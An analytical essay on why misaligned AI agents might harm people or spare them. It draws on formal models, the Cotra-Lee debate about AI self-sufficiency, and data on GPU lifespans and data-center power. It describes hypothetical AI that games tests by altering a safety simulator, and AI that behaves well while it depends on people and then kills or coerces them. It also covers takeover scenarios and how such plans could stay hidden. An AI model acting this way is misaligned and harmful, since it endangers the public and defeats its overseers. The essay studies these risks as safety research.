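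In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) blames the risk of catastrophe on what he calls the standard model of building AI systems, in which designers choose a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it. He argues that outside the laboratory, designers have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. A highly competent machine can then cause a catastrophe without malice and without inventing any goal of its own.

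One might still expect an agent to leave alone whatever its goal ignores. Two formal models explain why it often wouldn't.

### Taking resources from places the goal ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources such as energy or machines, others produce them, and the agent can use resources gained in one region in another. The agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state there gets the same score.

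Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, but the region has resources that yield more than the agent uses to get them, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every one of its best plans involves taking resources from that region. This is because a plan that spares the region scores the same there and has a lower total score across all other regions.

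Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent will still take the resources if, by its own scoring, it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a world made of bits, each of which is a one, a zero or burnt out. The agent wants ones. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend that unit to turn a zero into a one. Suppose the region it cares about holds four zeros and the region it ignores holds four bits of any kind. If it spares the ignored region, it has to burn two of its own zeros to convert the other two and finishes with two ones. If it burns all four bits in the ignored region, it finishes with four ones.

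These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. Only the final state counts. Regions affect one another only through the resources that the agent moves between them. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so its hardware never wears out and nothing it does in a region can break it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent an agent's destruction only crudely, for example by adding a rule that the agent can do nothing more once certain regions reach certain states.

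Neyer objected to this model because real machines break and need repair. Adding hardware failure to the example protects some of the ignored region, but less than one might hope. Suppose two of the region's four bits keep the agent running, and burning either would stop it. The agent would spare only those two because it needs them, burn the other two, and sacrifice one of its own zeros, finishing with three ones. As Neyer argued, an agent that didn't know which bits it needed might spare more bits if it had enough to lose.

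### Features left out of the objective

People and agents in the same place also compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world in which a person cares about several features and an AI agent's objective includes only some of them. That world can hold only so much of all the features at once, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

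Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's actions lead to a settled final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something the objective includes.

An invented town shows how this works when the agent also has needs. The town has four features: computing, electricity, clean water and farmland. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint taken from one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples. The townspeople value the sum of all four features. The agent's only goal is computing, but each unit of computing requires a unit of electricity.

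| State of the town | Computing | Electricity | Clean water | Farmland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway through | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| At the end, if computing needed no electricity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The townspeople gain at first, because the agent moves resources from things they have plenty of to things they lack, and anyone judging it on this early record would think well of it. Later they lose more than they gained. The electricity supply does very well even though the goal doesn't mention it, because the agent's need for electricity has the same effect as adding it to the objective. That need doesn't protect the water or the farmland. The final total overstates how well the townspeople do, because it treats computing as a replacement for water, which a town cannot survive without.

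Another theorem gives conditions under which pursuing any incomplete objective eventually lowers people's welfare below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one feature the objective omits can decline a great deal.

In this model, the agent harms things its objective omits because they use resources it wants. An agent that wants more computing has no reason to worsen features of the town that use nothing it could use, such as the street names. Leaving something out of the agent's objective is therefore dangerous only if the agent can gain by sacrificing it.

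Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the agent holds every omitted feature constant, its progress is a real gain for people, but nobody can list all those features. Their other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable coding agent that maintains a power company's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of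 a catastrophic blackout.

Dependence could help here if the agent ran on the same grid and still had plenty of work to do, because it would then need the safety margin that its reward leaves out. An agent running on servers in another country would not need that margin. The blackout would still count against its reward, but perhaps only as one more outage.

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can fix any loophole they know about, but worry that there are too many to find in advance. They prove that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent may require an impractical amount of information. The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about others, except perhaps a group of close equivalents. That assumption probably overstates the difficulty, since ruling out one kind of blackout usually gives some information about the other kinds.

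### When an agent's needs protect other people

If a data center and a hospital share a power line, an agent that needs the line for its work also protects the hospital's supply. That protection disappears if the agent can separate its own supply from the hospital's. Suppose the line can carry 100 megawatts on a hot afternoon, when the data center needs 80 and the hospital and nearby homes need 30. An agent that controls only its own computers has to use less power or risk losing the line. An agent that also controls the switches can keep running at full power by disconnecting 10 megawatts of demand from the hospital or the homes. Human grid operators also disconnect customers to save a grid, but they normally try to spare hospitals. An indifferent agent would disconnect whichever customers were easiest to cut off.

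An agent and the people near it may also need different things from a resource they share. A data center's cooling water has to be cool and reasonably clean, but not safe to drink, so an agent could protect a river's flow while ignoring a poison in it. A data center with large batteries may keep running through a power cut that would endanger a patient on a ventilator at home. But if the agent's chips need a steadier voltage than household appliances do, everyone on the same line may get a better supply than they need.

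Whether an agent's needs protect other people depends partly on how engineers build the infrastructure and who controls it. If a hospital shares a power line with the data center the agent runs on, and the agent can't control the switches, the agent has a reason to keep the hospital's power on. But sharing the line also exposes the hospital to the agent's mistakes, so a separate line might be safer even without that protection.

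### When need itself causes harm

An agent has no reason to protect or take something it doesn't need. For example, an aquifer might refill by 100 units of water a year, of which a town uses 70. A data center then moves in and could use 60 for cooling.

If the data center were air-cooled, the agent running it would leave the water alone. If the agent needs water but gives little weight to the future, it takes 60 units on top of the town's 70, total use rises to 130, and the aquifer slowly runs down. If it is patient and controls the pumps, it also takes 60 but limits the town to 40, and the aquifer lasts indefinitely. The patient agent protects the aquifer better than the impatient one, but it does so by immediately taking 30 units away from the town.

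An agent that depends on a shared resource has a reason to protect the resource, but that reason doesn't extend to other people's share of it. An agent that needs more electricity might outbid a factory for it, and one that buys up chips might leave a hospital waiting for new equipment. Neither purchase damages the power station or the chip plant, so dependence gives the agent no reason to hold back. Its demand may encourage companies to build more power stations and chip plants, which could eventually benefit everyone, but these take years to build and the shortage begins at once.

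### An economy that maintains only what machines need

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined an economy that maintains what machines need but not what people need. In his story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade with one another, because they can negotiate faster than people. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can operate without outside companies. The companies' goals amount roughly to maximizing production in their own industries.

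At first people do well, because goods are cheap and displaced workers receive generous payments. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended facilities. Eventually people run out of "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

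The production web would have reason to maintain its power stations, mines and factories throughout the story, so someone living near the end of it might have reliable electricity but no clean water.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it reaches the same result whichever companies or machines take each step. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. Changing one company's goals would not be enough, because competitors could take its place.

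In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell compare the production web to an algal bloom. Algae live on sunlight and materials from the sea, and some release toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. The algae can flourish without either. Critch and Russell argue that once automated companies supply one another with everything they consume, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people.

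That reason may weaken well before the water runs out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with several governments passing laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. Other countries then offer tax breaks to attract the automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. A company without human workers has less reason to want either nearby, so it can prosper in a country that lets its public services decay.

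The production web is a fictional scenario. It could come true only if machines were able to replace all the human work that keeps the economy running, governments failed to act during the prosperous years, and the companies' goals diverged from their owners' interests. A fully automated company that served its shareholders well could trade in the same web and still spend its profits on keeping farmland and water in good condition, because its shareholders would need them.

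Critch's emphasis on competition suggests the reply that a company spending money on farmland would fall behind one that didn't. How far it would fall behind depends on the cost of keeping the world habitable for people.

### How much would it cost to spare people?

AI alignment researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano debated a more extreme version of this question in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. The post is about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that is completely indifferent to life on Earth. Both researchers assume that such a system could run without human help.

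Soares argues that the agent would destroy life on Earth because it would gain something by doing so. One gain would be energy. According to his earlier paper with Benson-Tilsen, each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. Burning all the living matter would give the agent a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight.

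That is tiny compared with the energy available in the rest of the solar system, but Soares points out that the AI could take both. It would leave living things alone only if collecting their energy took more energy than it yielded. Even then, it might surround the sun with machines to capture its light, and the Earth would freeze. He adds that people might build a rival superintelligence, which would give the AI a reason to kill them on purpose.

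Christiano agreed that developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people. He thought the damage would more plausibly come from industrial by-products ruining the climate than from machines around the sun. But he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Sparing people would take so little time and so few resources that even a slight wish for them to survive would outweigh the gain. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

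Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. Christiano did not claim that such an AI would spare people. He thought such an AI was possible, but a less likely cause of mass death than conflict between AI systems, violence during a takeover by a weaker AI, or an AI with preferences that clashed with human survival.

The theorem about an agent that cares a little helps show where Soares and Christiano disagree. Such an agent still strips a region if the gain elsewhere exceeds its concern for the region. Soares's argument can succeed even if the gain is very small, but only if the AI has no concern for people and no other reason to keep them alive, such as using them as workers or trading partners. For Christiano's argument, a very small concern can be enough if the AI gives up even less by sparing people. His argument also fails if the AI has an equally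 slight wish to see them gone.

The concern must also be for actual people. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation of humanity, much as people trying to preserve a wilderness might alter it to suit their tastes.

Christiano's low estimate of the AI's loss depends on the AI being patient. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, a one-month delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4%. That is still small, but it is about four million times larger than one part in a billion, and an AI that cared about people just enough to accept the smaller loss would not accept the larger one. Christiano listed a high discount rate among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people.

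An AI also loses more by waiting if it has rivals. Growing a few days faster brings little lasting benefit to a whole society of AI systems, but it may give one of them a much larger share than the others. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. If an AI in such a race waited a month, it might lose most of what it was competing for, and a slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it wait.

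## How long will AI depend on human-run industry, and what happens as substitutes appear?

Soares and Christiano argued about an AI that could already run without people. Today's AI systems still need people, so an agent with long-term plans would lose nearly everything if it killed those who keep it running. That dependence is one of the strongest restraints an agent could have, but it lasts only until something else can do those people's work.

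### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would soon stop too, because nobody would be left to run the power plants, replace broken parts or manufacture chips.

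AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but says the AI could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them. Robots with hands as good as ours would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have capable hands and still have to learn a trade.

The AI could test its skills before attacking anyone. AI Impacts answers that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than a hidden goal. The AI might instead persuade or force skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all the relevant workers, who live all over the world, and not just a few who were easy to influence.

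An AI that was willing to wait might learn what it needed without doing anything suspicious, whereas both replies assume that its preparations would be recognizable. A company that automates a chip plant is running much the same test as the AI would, and will probably advertise the results. The skilled workers already cooperate because their employers pay them.

AI Impacts also grants that self-preservation doesn't always prevent violence, since some people commit murder-suicide. An AI might destroy itself by mistake if it could cause a catastrophe but had not worked out who maintained its electricity supply.

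Other critics think the AI could survive for a while on the hardware it already had. A commenter on Neyer's *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* suggested that it could keep many of its disk drives switched off in reserve and store more than three copies of its data. It might then last a decade without maintenance while it built its own supply chain. The commenter added that fans, capacitors and spinning disks usually fail before silicon chips, which are the hardest parts to make.

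### How long do the chips last?

AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors (GPUs) last five to seven years, so the AI would have that long to rebuild the industry that makes them. Newer evidence suggests it would have longer.

The most pessimistic estimate of GPU lifespan is one to three years under heavy use, which Tom's Hardware attributed to an unnamed Google architect. Tom's Hardware also calculated a failure rate of about 9% a year from a training run at Meta, where faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted interruptions rather than permanent failures, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. On Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois, operators replaced about 0.4% of one type of GPU a year and 0.8% of a newer type, though the second rate is based on only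 two replacements.

Older machines have run for longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* discusses Titan, a supercomputer that operated from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. Over 90% of those in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with just over 60% in the warmest. Google has also reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full load.

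Owners often retire chips that still work. Fortune (2026) reports an investor's estimate that AI hardware is profitable for only about three years. An AI that had killed its customers and could not buy newer chips would not need to make a profit, so it would keep using its old chips until they failed.

Many of the chips could therefore plausibly last a decade, but they would still need attention. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined two and a half years of errors on the Delta cluster. About once every ten hours across the cluster, the small processor that manages a GPU stopped responding, and staff had to restart the machine. One memory fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone to reset the chip. An AI with administrator access could probably handle most of these faults, since a restart is usually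 a command, but it couldn't push a loose card back into its socket.

Delta also had eight system-wide outages, none caused by GPU errors. Three came from the network, two from file storage, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. This supports AI Impacts' wider argument, even though its chip estimate looks too low, because an AI can't run without electricity however long its chips last.

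To survive the gap, the AI would also need power and cooling that could run for years without people. Even then, it might fail to rebuild in time. Suppose it puts the chance of failure at 20%, and thinks that waiting until it has replaced people would remove the risk. It would then be willing to wait up to four years with an annual discount factor of 0.95, or up to 22 years with a factor of 0.99. If waiting carries no dangers of its own, dependence gives a patient AI a strong reason to delay killing people, but no reason to abandon the plan.

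### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed calling AI systems *self-sufficient* once this dependence ends, meaning that they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

To keep running without human-run industry, AI agents would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the data centers and the robots doing the repairs. They could produce the first extra copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but further copies would need more hardware. That means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and constructing buildings to put them in. The agents would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry, and perhaps a solar storm that damaged the grid.

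Cotra's definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have built. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people still ran the stations and few robots existed, it could lose its electricity before it had built enough robots. She doesn't expect the delay in building what AI needs to last long, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate anything that AI could do faster and more cheaply. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

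She also warns that AI systems could take over the world while they still needed people for physical work. An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone, but it could do a great deal of harm without being self-sufficient.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for the publication Understanding AI, expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. He accepts that AI might be intelligent enough within ten years; his doubts are mostly about the machines it would have to operate.

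Cotra points out that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects that their main weakness is their control software, in which case better AI would make the existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Dancing is easier for robots than picking up something delicate without crushing it.

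Lee worries even more about repair. A robot is a poor replacement for a worker if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to return to the factory. People can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. His favorite cautionary example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years before the debate, he wrote that the robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough.

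The number of working robots depends on repair as well as production. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That could be enough for Cotra, who thinks a reasonably large AI civilization would need millions of bodies. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion, and the total would not reach 100 million until the fourteenth year. Both totals assume that the robots last. If each lasted only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

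They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. They would lack what thousands of workers in Taiwan know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks, because chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating the work is therefore profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

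That second answer would help an AI only if it could survive its early failures. It may be able to ruin a few thousand wafers while learning to make chips, as long as older chips still work. Causing blackouts while learning to balance a power grid would be much riskier, because the AI would be running on that grid.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She can imagine a later stage when millions of robots do most of the physical work and a few thousand people do the rest. Lee thinks the remaining jobs are too scattered for so few people to cover, since someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine fails and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a fiber-optic cable. He expects specialized robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs, with people still doing the remainder.

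Lee's examples are good evidence about how quickly companies deploy machines when people do the engineering, but weaker evidence about how quickly deployment would happen if AI designed the robots and factories. Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which highly intelligent AI develops tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

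### Restraint can end before the need does

An agent doesn't have to be self-sufficient to stop protecting something. The table adds a substitute to the decision rule's base case, where the gain from the damaging act is 5.

| Share supplied by the substitute (s) | Switching cost | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.2 | Refrain |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.1 | Refrain |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4.9 | Act |
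| 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | Act |
| 0.8 | 40 | 6.4 | Refrain |

The agent stops holding back once the substitute can do about 59% of the job. It would still be much worse off without the resource, but a 10% risk of that loss no longer outweighs the gain. A worse substitute would be enough if the gain were larger. If the act were certain to destroy the resource, the substitute would have to do about 96% of the job.

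Losses from switching to a substitute restore some restraint. An agent might, for example, lose weeks of work while it moved to another data center. If the substitute does 80% of the job, any switching loss above about 26 is enough to make the agent refrain.

This protection disappears if somebody has already paid for the substitute. An agent would not spend 40 to gain 5, but if the owners of its data center install generators for their own reasons, the agent can switch to them for almost nothing.

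In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes similar stages for whole industries. She asks how far an industry's output would fall if people stopped working in it. In every major industry so far, it would have fallen to zero, because even the best tractors don't run a farm by themselves. AI reaches what she calls adequacy when it can produce anything at all without people, parity when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if people left.

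Adequacy corresponds to s rising above zero, and supremacy to s rising above 1. Above 1, the agent's expected loss is negative if switching itself causes no loss, so the agent would gain from people's absence even if the damaging act brought no other benefit. Parity is a less useful guide to restraint. An industry might lose 90% of its output without AI and 70% without people. It would be past parity, but an AI would still have a lot to lose from people's absence.

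### Substitutes for each need

An agent can have a good substitute for one resource and none for another, so it may stop protecting the power grid years before it could manage without technicians.

#### Power

Data-center companies are already building substitutes for the public grid. Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 US data centers, planned or operating in mid-2026, that would generate their own power. Their combined capacity was about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned US data-center capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, mostly at xAI's Colossus sites near Memphis. By October, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026).

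The companies are doing this to save time. A grid connection in Virginia can take seven years, and a large AI data center can earn more than $10 billion a year per gigawatt. But an agent at such a site has much less reason to care whether the public grid works. In El Paso, 813 small gas generators with no connection to the grid will supply a Meta data center for at least five years. An agent running there could keep working through a city blackout it had helped cause, for example by damaging the utility's software.

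The site still needs gas. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt power plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and a project in New Jersey has struggled to get an air permit. Tom's Hardware notes that data centers also need spare generators to cover failures and maintenance. So the agent has a reason to protect the pipeline and the mechanics who maintain the generators. If the same pipeline feeds the city's power stations, protecting it also benefits the city.

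Most AI agents still rely on the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints* that it supplies most US data-center demand, though they expect well over half of new data centers to rely on on-site power from 2028. Orders for on-site power equipment support a rapid increase. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of binding orders. However, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition and doubts about reliability are challenging the largest projects.

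#### Other computers and networks

The supply-chain map in GLOBAÏA's *AI Backbone* (2026) shows millions of GPUs spread over a few thousand sites. An agent that needs only a few machines could move to almost any of those sites if it has an account there and a recent copy of its work, so it has little reason to protect a particular data center. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is much harder to move because few sites have that many free.

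Having many sites doesn't help if they all rely on the same network, or if an attack that spreads between computers can reach them all. Substitutes may also have limits. After Ash disabled its email, people who knew only its email address could not reach it through Discord.

#### Data

Developers can partly replace human writing with synthetic data, which is data produced by AI. This works best where a computer can check the results. For example, an AI can write a programming exercise, attempt it and run a test to check its answer, all without human help. But it can't find out yesterday's electricity demand, or the result of a medical trial that nobody has run, by generating data. An agent may therefore not need people to supply practice problems, but if it needs current facts, it still has a reason to keep the people and instruments that record them.

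Saved copies, such as the Wikipedia articles that developers have already downloaded, are a substitute too, but they slowly go out of date.

#### Factories and repairs

The people who build and repair things are the hardest to replace. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes the shortage of skilled workers as a limit on AI growth in the United States, alongside chips and power. Electricians, pipefitters and welders still wire and cool data centers, and technology companies are paying to train more of them.

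Chip production has even fewer alternatives. According to GLOBAÏA, all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, come from the Dutch town of Veldhoven. Even if robots could run a chip plant in Taiwan, the plant would still need new scanners from Veldhoven. Lee thinks most routine work inside chip plants is already automatic, leaving people to handle unexpected faults. Cotra wants someone to find out exactly which jobs people still do in chip plants and power stations.

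An agent in 2026 may therefore have a good substitute for the grid at a few sites, and for any single data center if its workload is small. It has no comparable substitute for the workers who keep the grid and data centers supplied, so it has much less reason to avoid cutting off a city's power than to avoid harming electricians worldwide.

### Replacement first, harm afterwards

People who write about AI catastrophes often include AI's dependence on human-run industry in their scenarios. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over a country, builds robots to run its industry and only then releases biological weapons. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* likewise describes AI systems profitably deploying helpful robots throughout the economy, and treats this as harder than killing people afterwards.

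The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In the darker of its two endings, an AI with its own goals cooperates with governments and companies while they build a robot economy. It kills people in 2030, when it no longer needs them. Cotra notes that the AI becomes self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into providing what it lacks.

Nobody has observed an AI carrying out such a plan, but these stories do follow from the incentives. An AI that needs people for now and expects to replace them has good reason to behave well in the meantime, so its good behavior would reveal very little about what it would do later.

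This is why Richard Ngo accepted Neyer's argument against suddenly killing humans but didn't think it ruled out gradually automating them away. Suppose a substitute for human workers improves by ten percentage points a year in the base case, with no switching cost. The agent refrains from the damaging act for the first five years and takes it in the sixth. Its goal never changes, and no single year's progress has to alarm anyone. The agent might not have to plan the change, because companies automate work for their own profit. One commenter suggested it could also quietly encourage more robotics research.

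Neyer agreed that gradual automation was likely but asked how long it would take and what it would lead to. He thought that if an AI spent a century merging people with machines, the result might be an improvement. He also doubted that replacing people would make economic sense, since they repair themselves, reproduce, and are made of some of the most common materials in the universe.

Neither reply gives people much security. A commenter asked why the AI would turn people into better versions of themselves when it could build robots that did what it wanted. Neyer's point about cost is stronger, and Lee's comparison between a worker's body and a robot with a failing elbow supports it. But Neyer's point describes current technology, and Cotra expects that machines will eventually do the work so well that people are no longer worth the cost of their food.

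### Would automated data centers give a warning?

If restraint lasts as long as AI needs people, it would be useful to know when that need is ending. Neyer proposed watching for a fully automated data center that could operate without a working global supply chain. He also proposed tracking how often data centers, long-distance optical networks and power plants need human help. The more often they need it, the greater the risk an AI would take by disrupting the economy.

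A data center that met Neyer's full condition would be a clear sign, but probably a late one, because it would need its own source of spare parts and new chips, which is most of what Cotra means by self-sufficiency. A data center with no human workers, where robots replace the disks, would meet only the easier half of Neyer's condition and would still stop when the spare disks ran out.

Restraint could fail long before AI can run industry without people. An agent that relies on a site with its own power plant may have little reason to protect the local grid, even if the site employs hundreds of people. Cotra expects nobody to notice when AI first becomes barely able to run an industry alone, because no company would hand over the work while people still did it much better. A sudden advance in tiny self-copying machines might also let AI do without data centers as we know them.

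Neyer's count of human interventions should show gradual change earlier, if it separates the kinds of help. Restarting a stalled chip and replacing a burnt-out transformer both count as interventions, but an AI can learn to do the restart through software. A sharp fall in the total might therefore mean only that AI had taken over the restarts. The count could also fall because operators had installed more spares, which would let a site run longer without people, but not indefinitely.

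Cotra and Lee suggest other things to measure. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, and especially how much they cost and how easily people can repair them. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would also track progress in robotic hands. Above all, she wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and how that number changes.

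She is particularly concerned about the point when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it might then rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly. A worldwide count of the people AI needs could hide how few it needs for some resources. The agent in El Paso might need nobody at the local electricity company while still relying on millions of people elsewhere for its gas, chips and repairs.

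## Does needing people's cooperation give an agent reason to treat people well?

Today's AI systems rely on millions of workers, so an AI with long-term plans has a reason to keep those workers alive, but not necessarily to treat them well or to spare anyone else. Suppose an indifferent agent runs a data center that it can't maintain without people. It might need their labor, their willing cooperation, or the institutions through which it hires them and buys parts.

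| What the agent needs | Whom this protects | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, such as replacing failed parts | The technicians, and whoever feeds and trains them | Force them to work |
| Willing cooperation, such as reporting faults nobody asked about | The same people, including from treatment that would make them stop caring | Deceive them, or abandon them when they are no longer useful |
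| Institutions, such as property law and courts | Anyone who owns something under the same law, even if they can't work | Let people who own nothing starve |

An agent can have one of these needs without the others. Plantation owners needed labor but obtained it without the workers' consent, while a company that earns its income from royalties needs courts but hardly any workers.

### Why an AI that is better at everything might still trade

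An AI that could do every job better than people might still gain by hiring them. Economists explain this by *comparative advantage*, which a person has in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Preparing her own tax return would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who needs a full hour but charges $300.

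The online post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with two goods and an AI that is far better at making both.

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video | Hamburgers given up for each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

Suppose the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Trading the video for any number of hamburgers between one and four would leave both better off than working alone.

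### When taking pays better than trading

The AI could do better still by taking the person's energy. The 10,000 joules the person spends on one video would be enough for the AI to make 500. If the person makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, but seizing the person's energy supply would give it a million. Even if a failed attempt ended all trade, the AI would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Counting the gains over a longer period wouldn't change this threshold, because it multiplies the gains from trade and from theft equally.

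The post explains that countries rarely face such lopsided choices, because one country is rarely better than another at everything. Much of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild and control.

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that both parties stay alive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky points out that horses were still sent to the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work can be worth less than its feed. Comparative advantage also didn't guarantee that European settlers would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

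Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 8.6 million joules a day. In his example, the person's work saves the AI only 1,000 joules. The AI can gain energy by trading with a person who already has food, but it would use far more than it gained if it had to supply the food itself.

Whether people have anything worth trading for depends partly on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, using one to steer a repair robot leaves less computing time for finding primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI might hire them to maintain its servers in exchange for something like a vaccine formula.

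If the AI is short of energy, however, people use up the resource it wants most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. A shortage of chips might also turn into a shortage of energy, since an AI that could build its own chip plants would keep making chips until another resource ran out.

The two sides also make different assumptions about enforcement. Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that can take what they want. Salib and Goldstein mainly discuss AI systems of roughly human ability, and propose giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Without those rights, an AI could not make anyone pay for the work it did, and its owner could confiscate whatever it earned.

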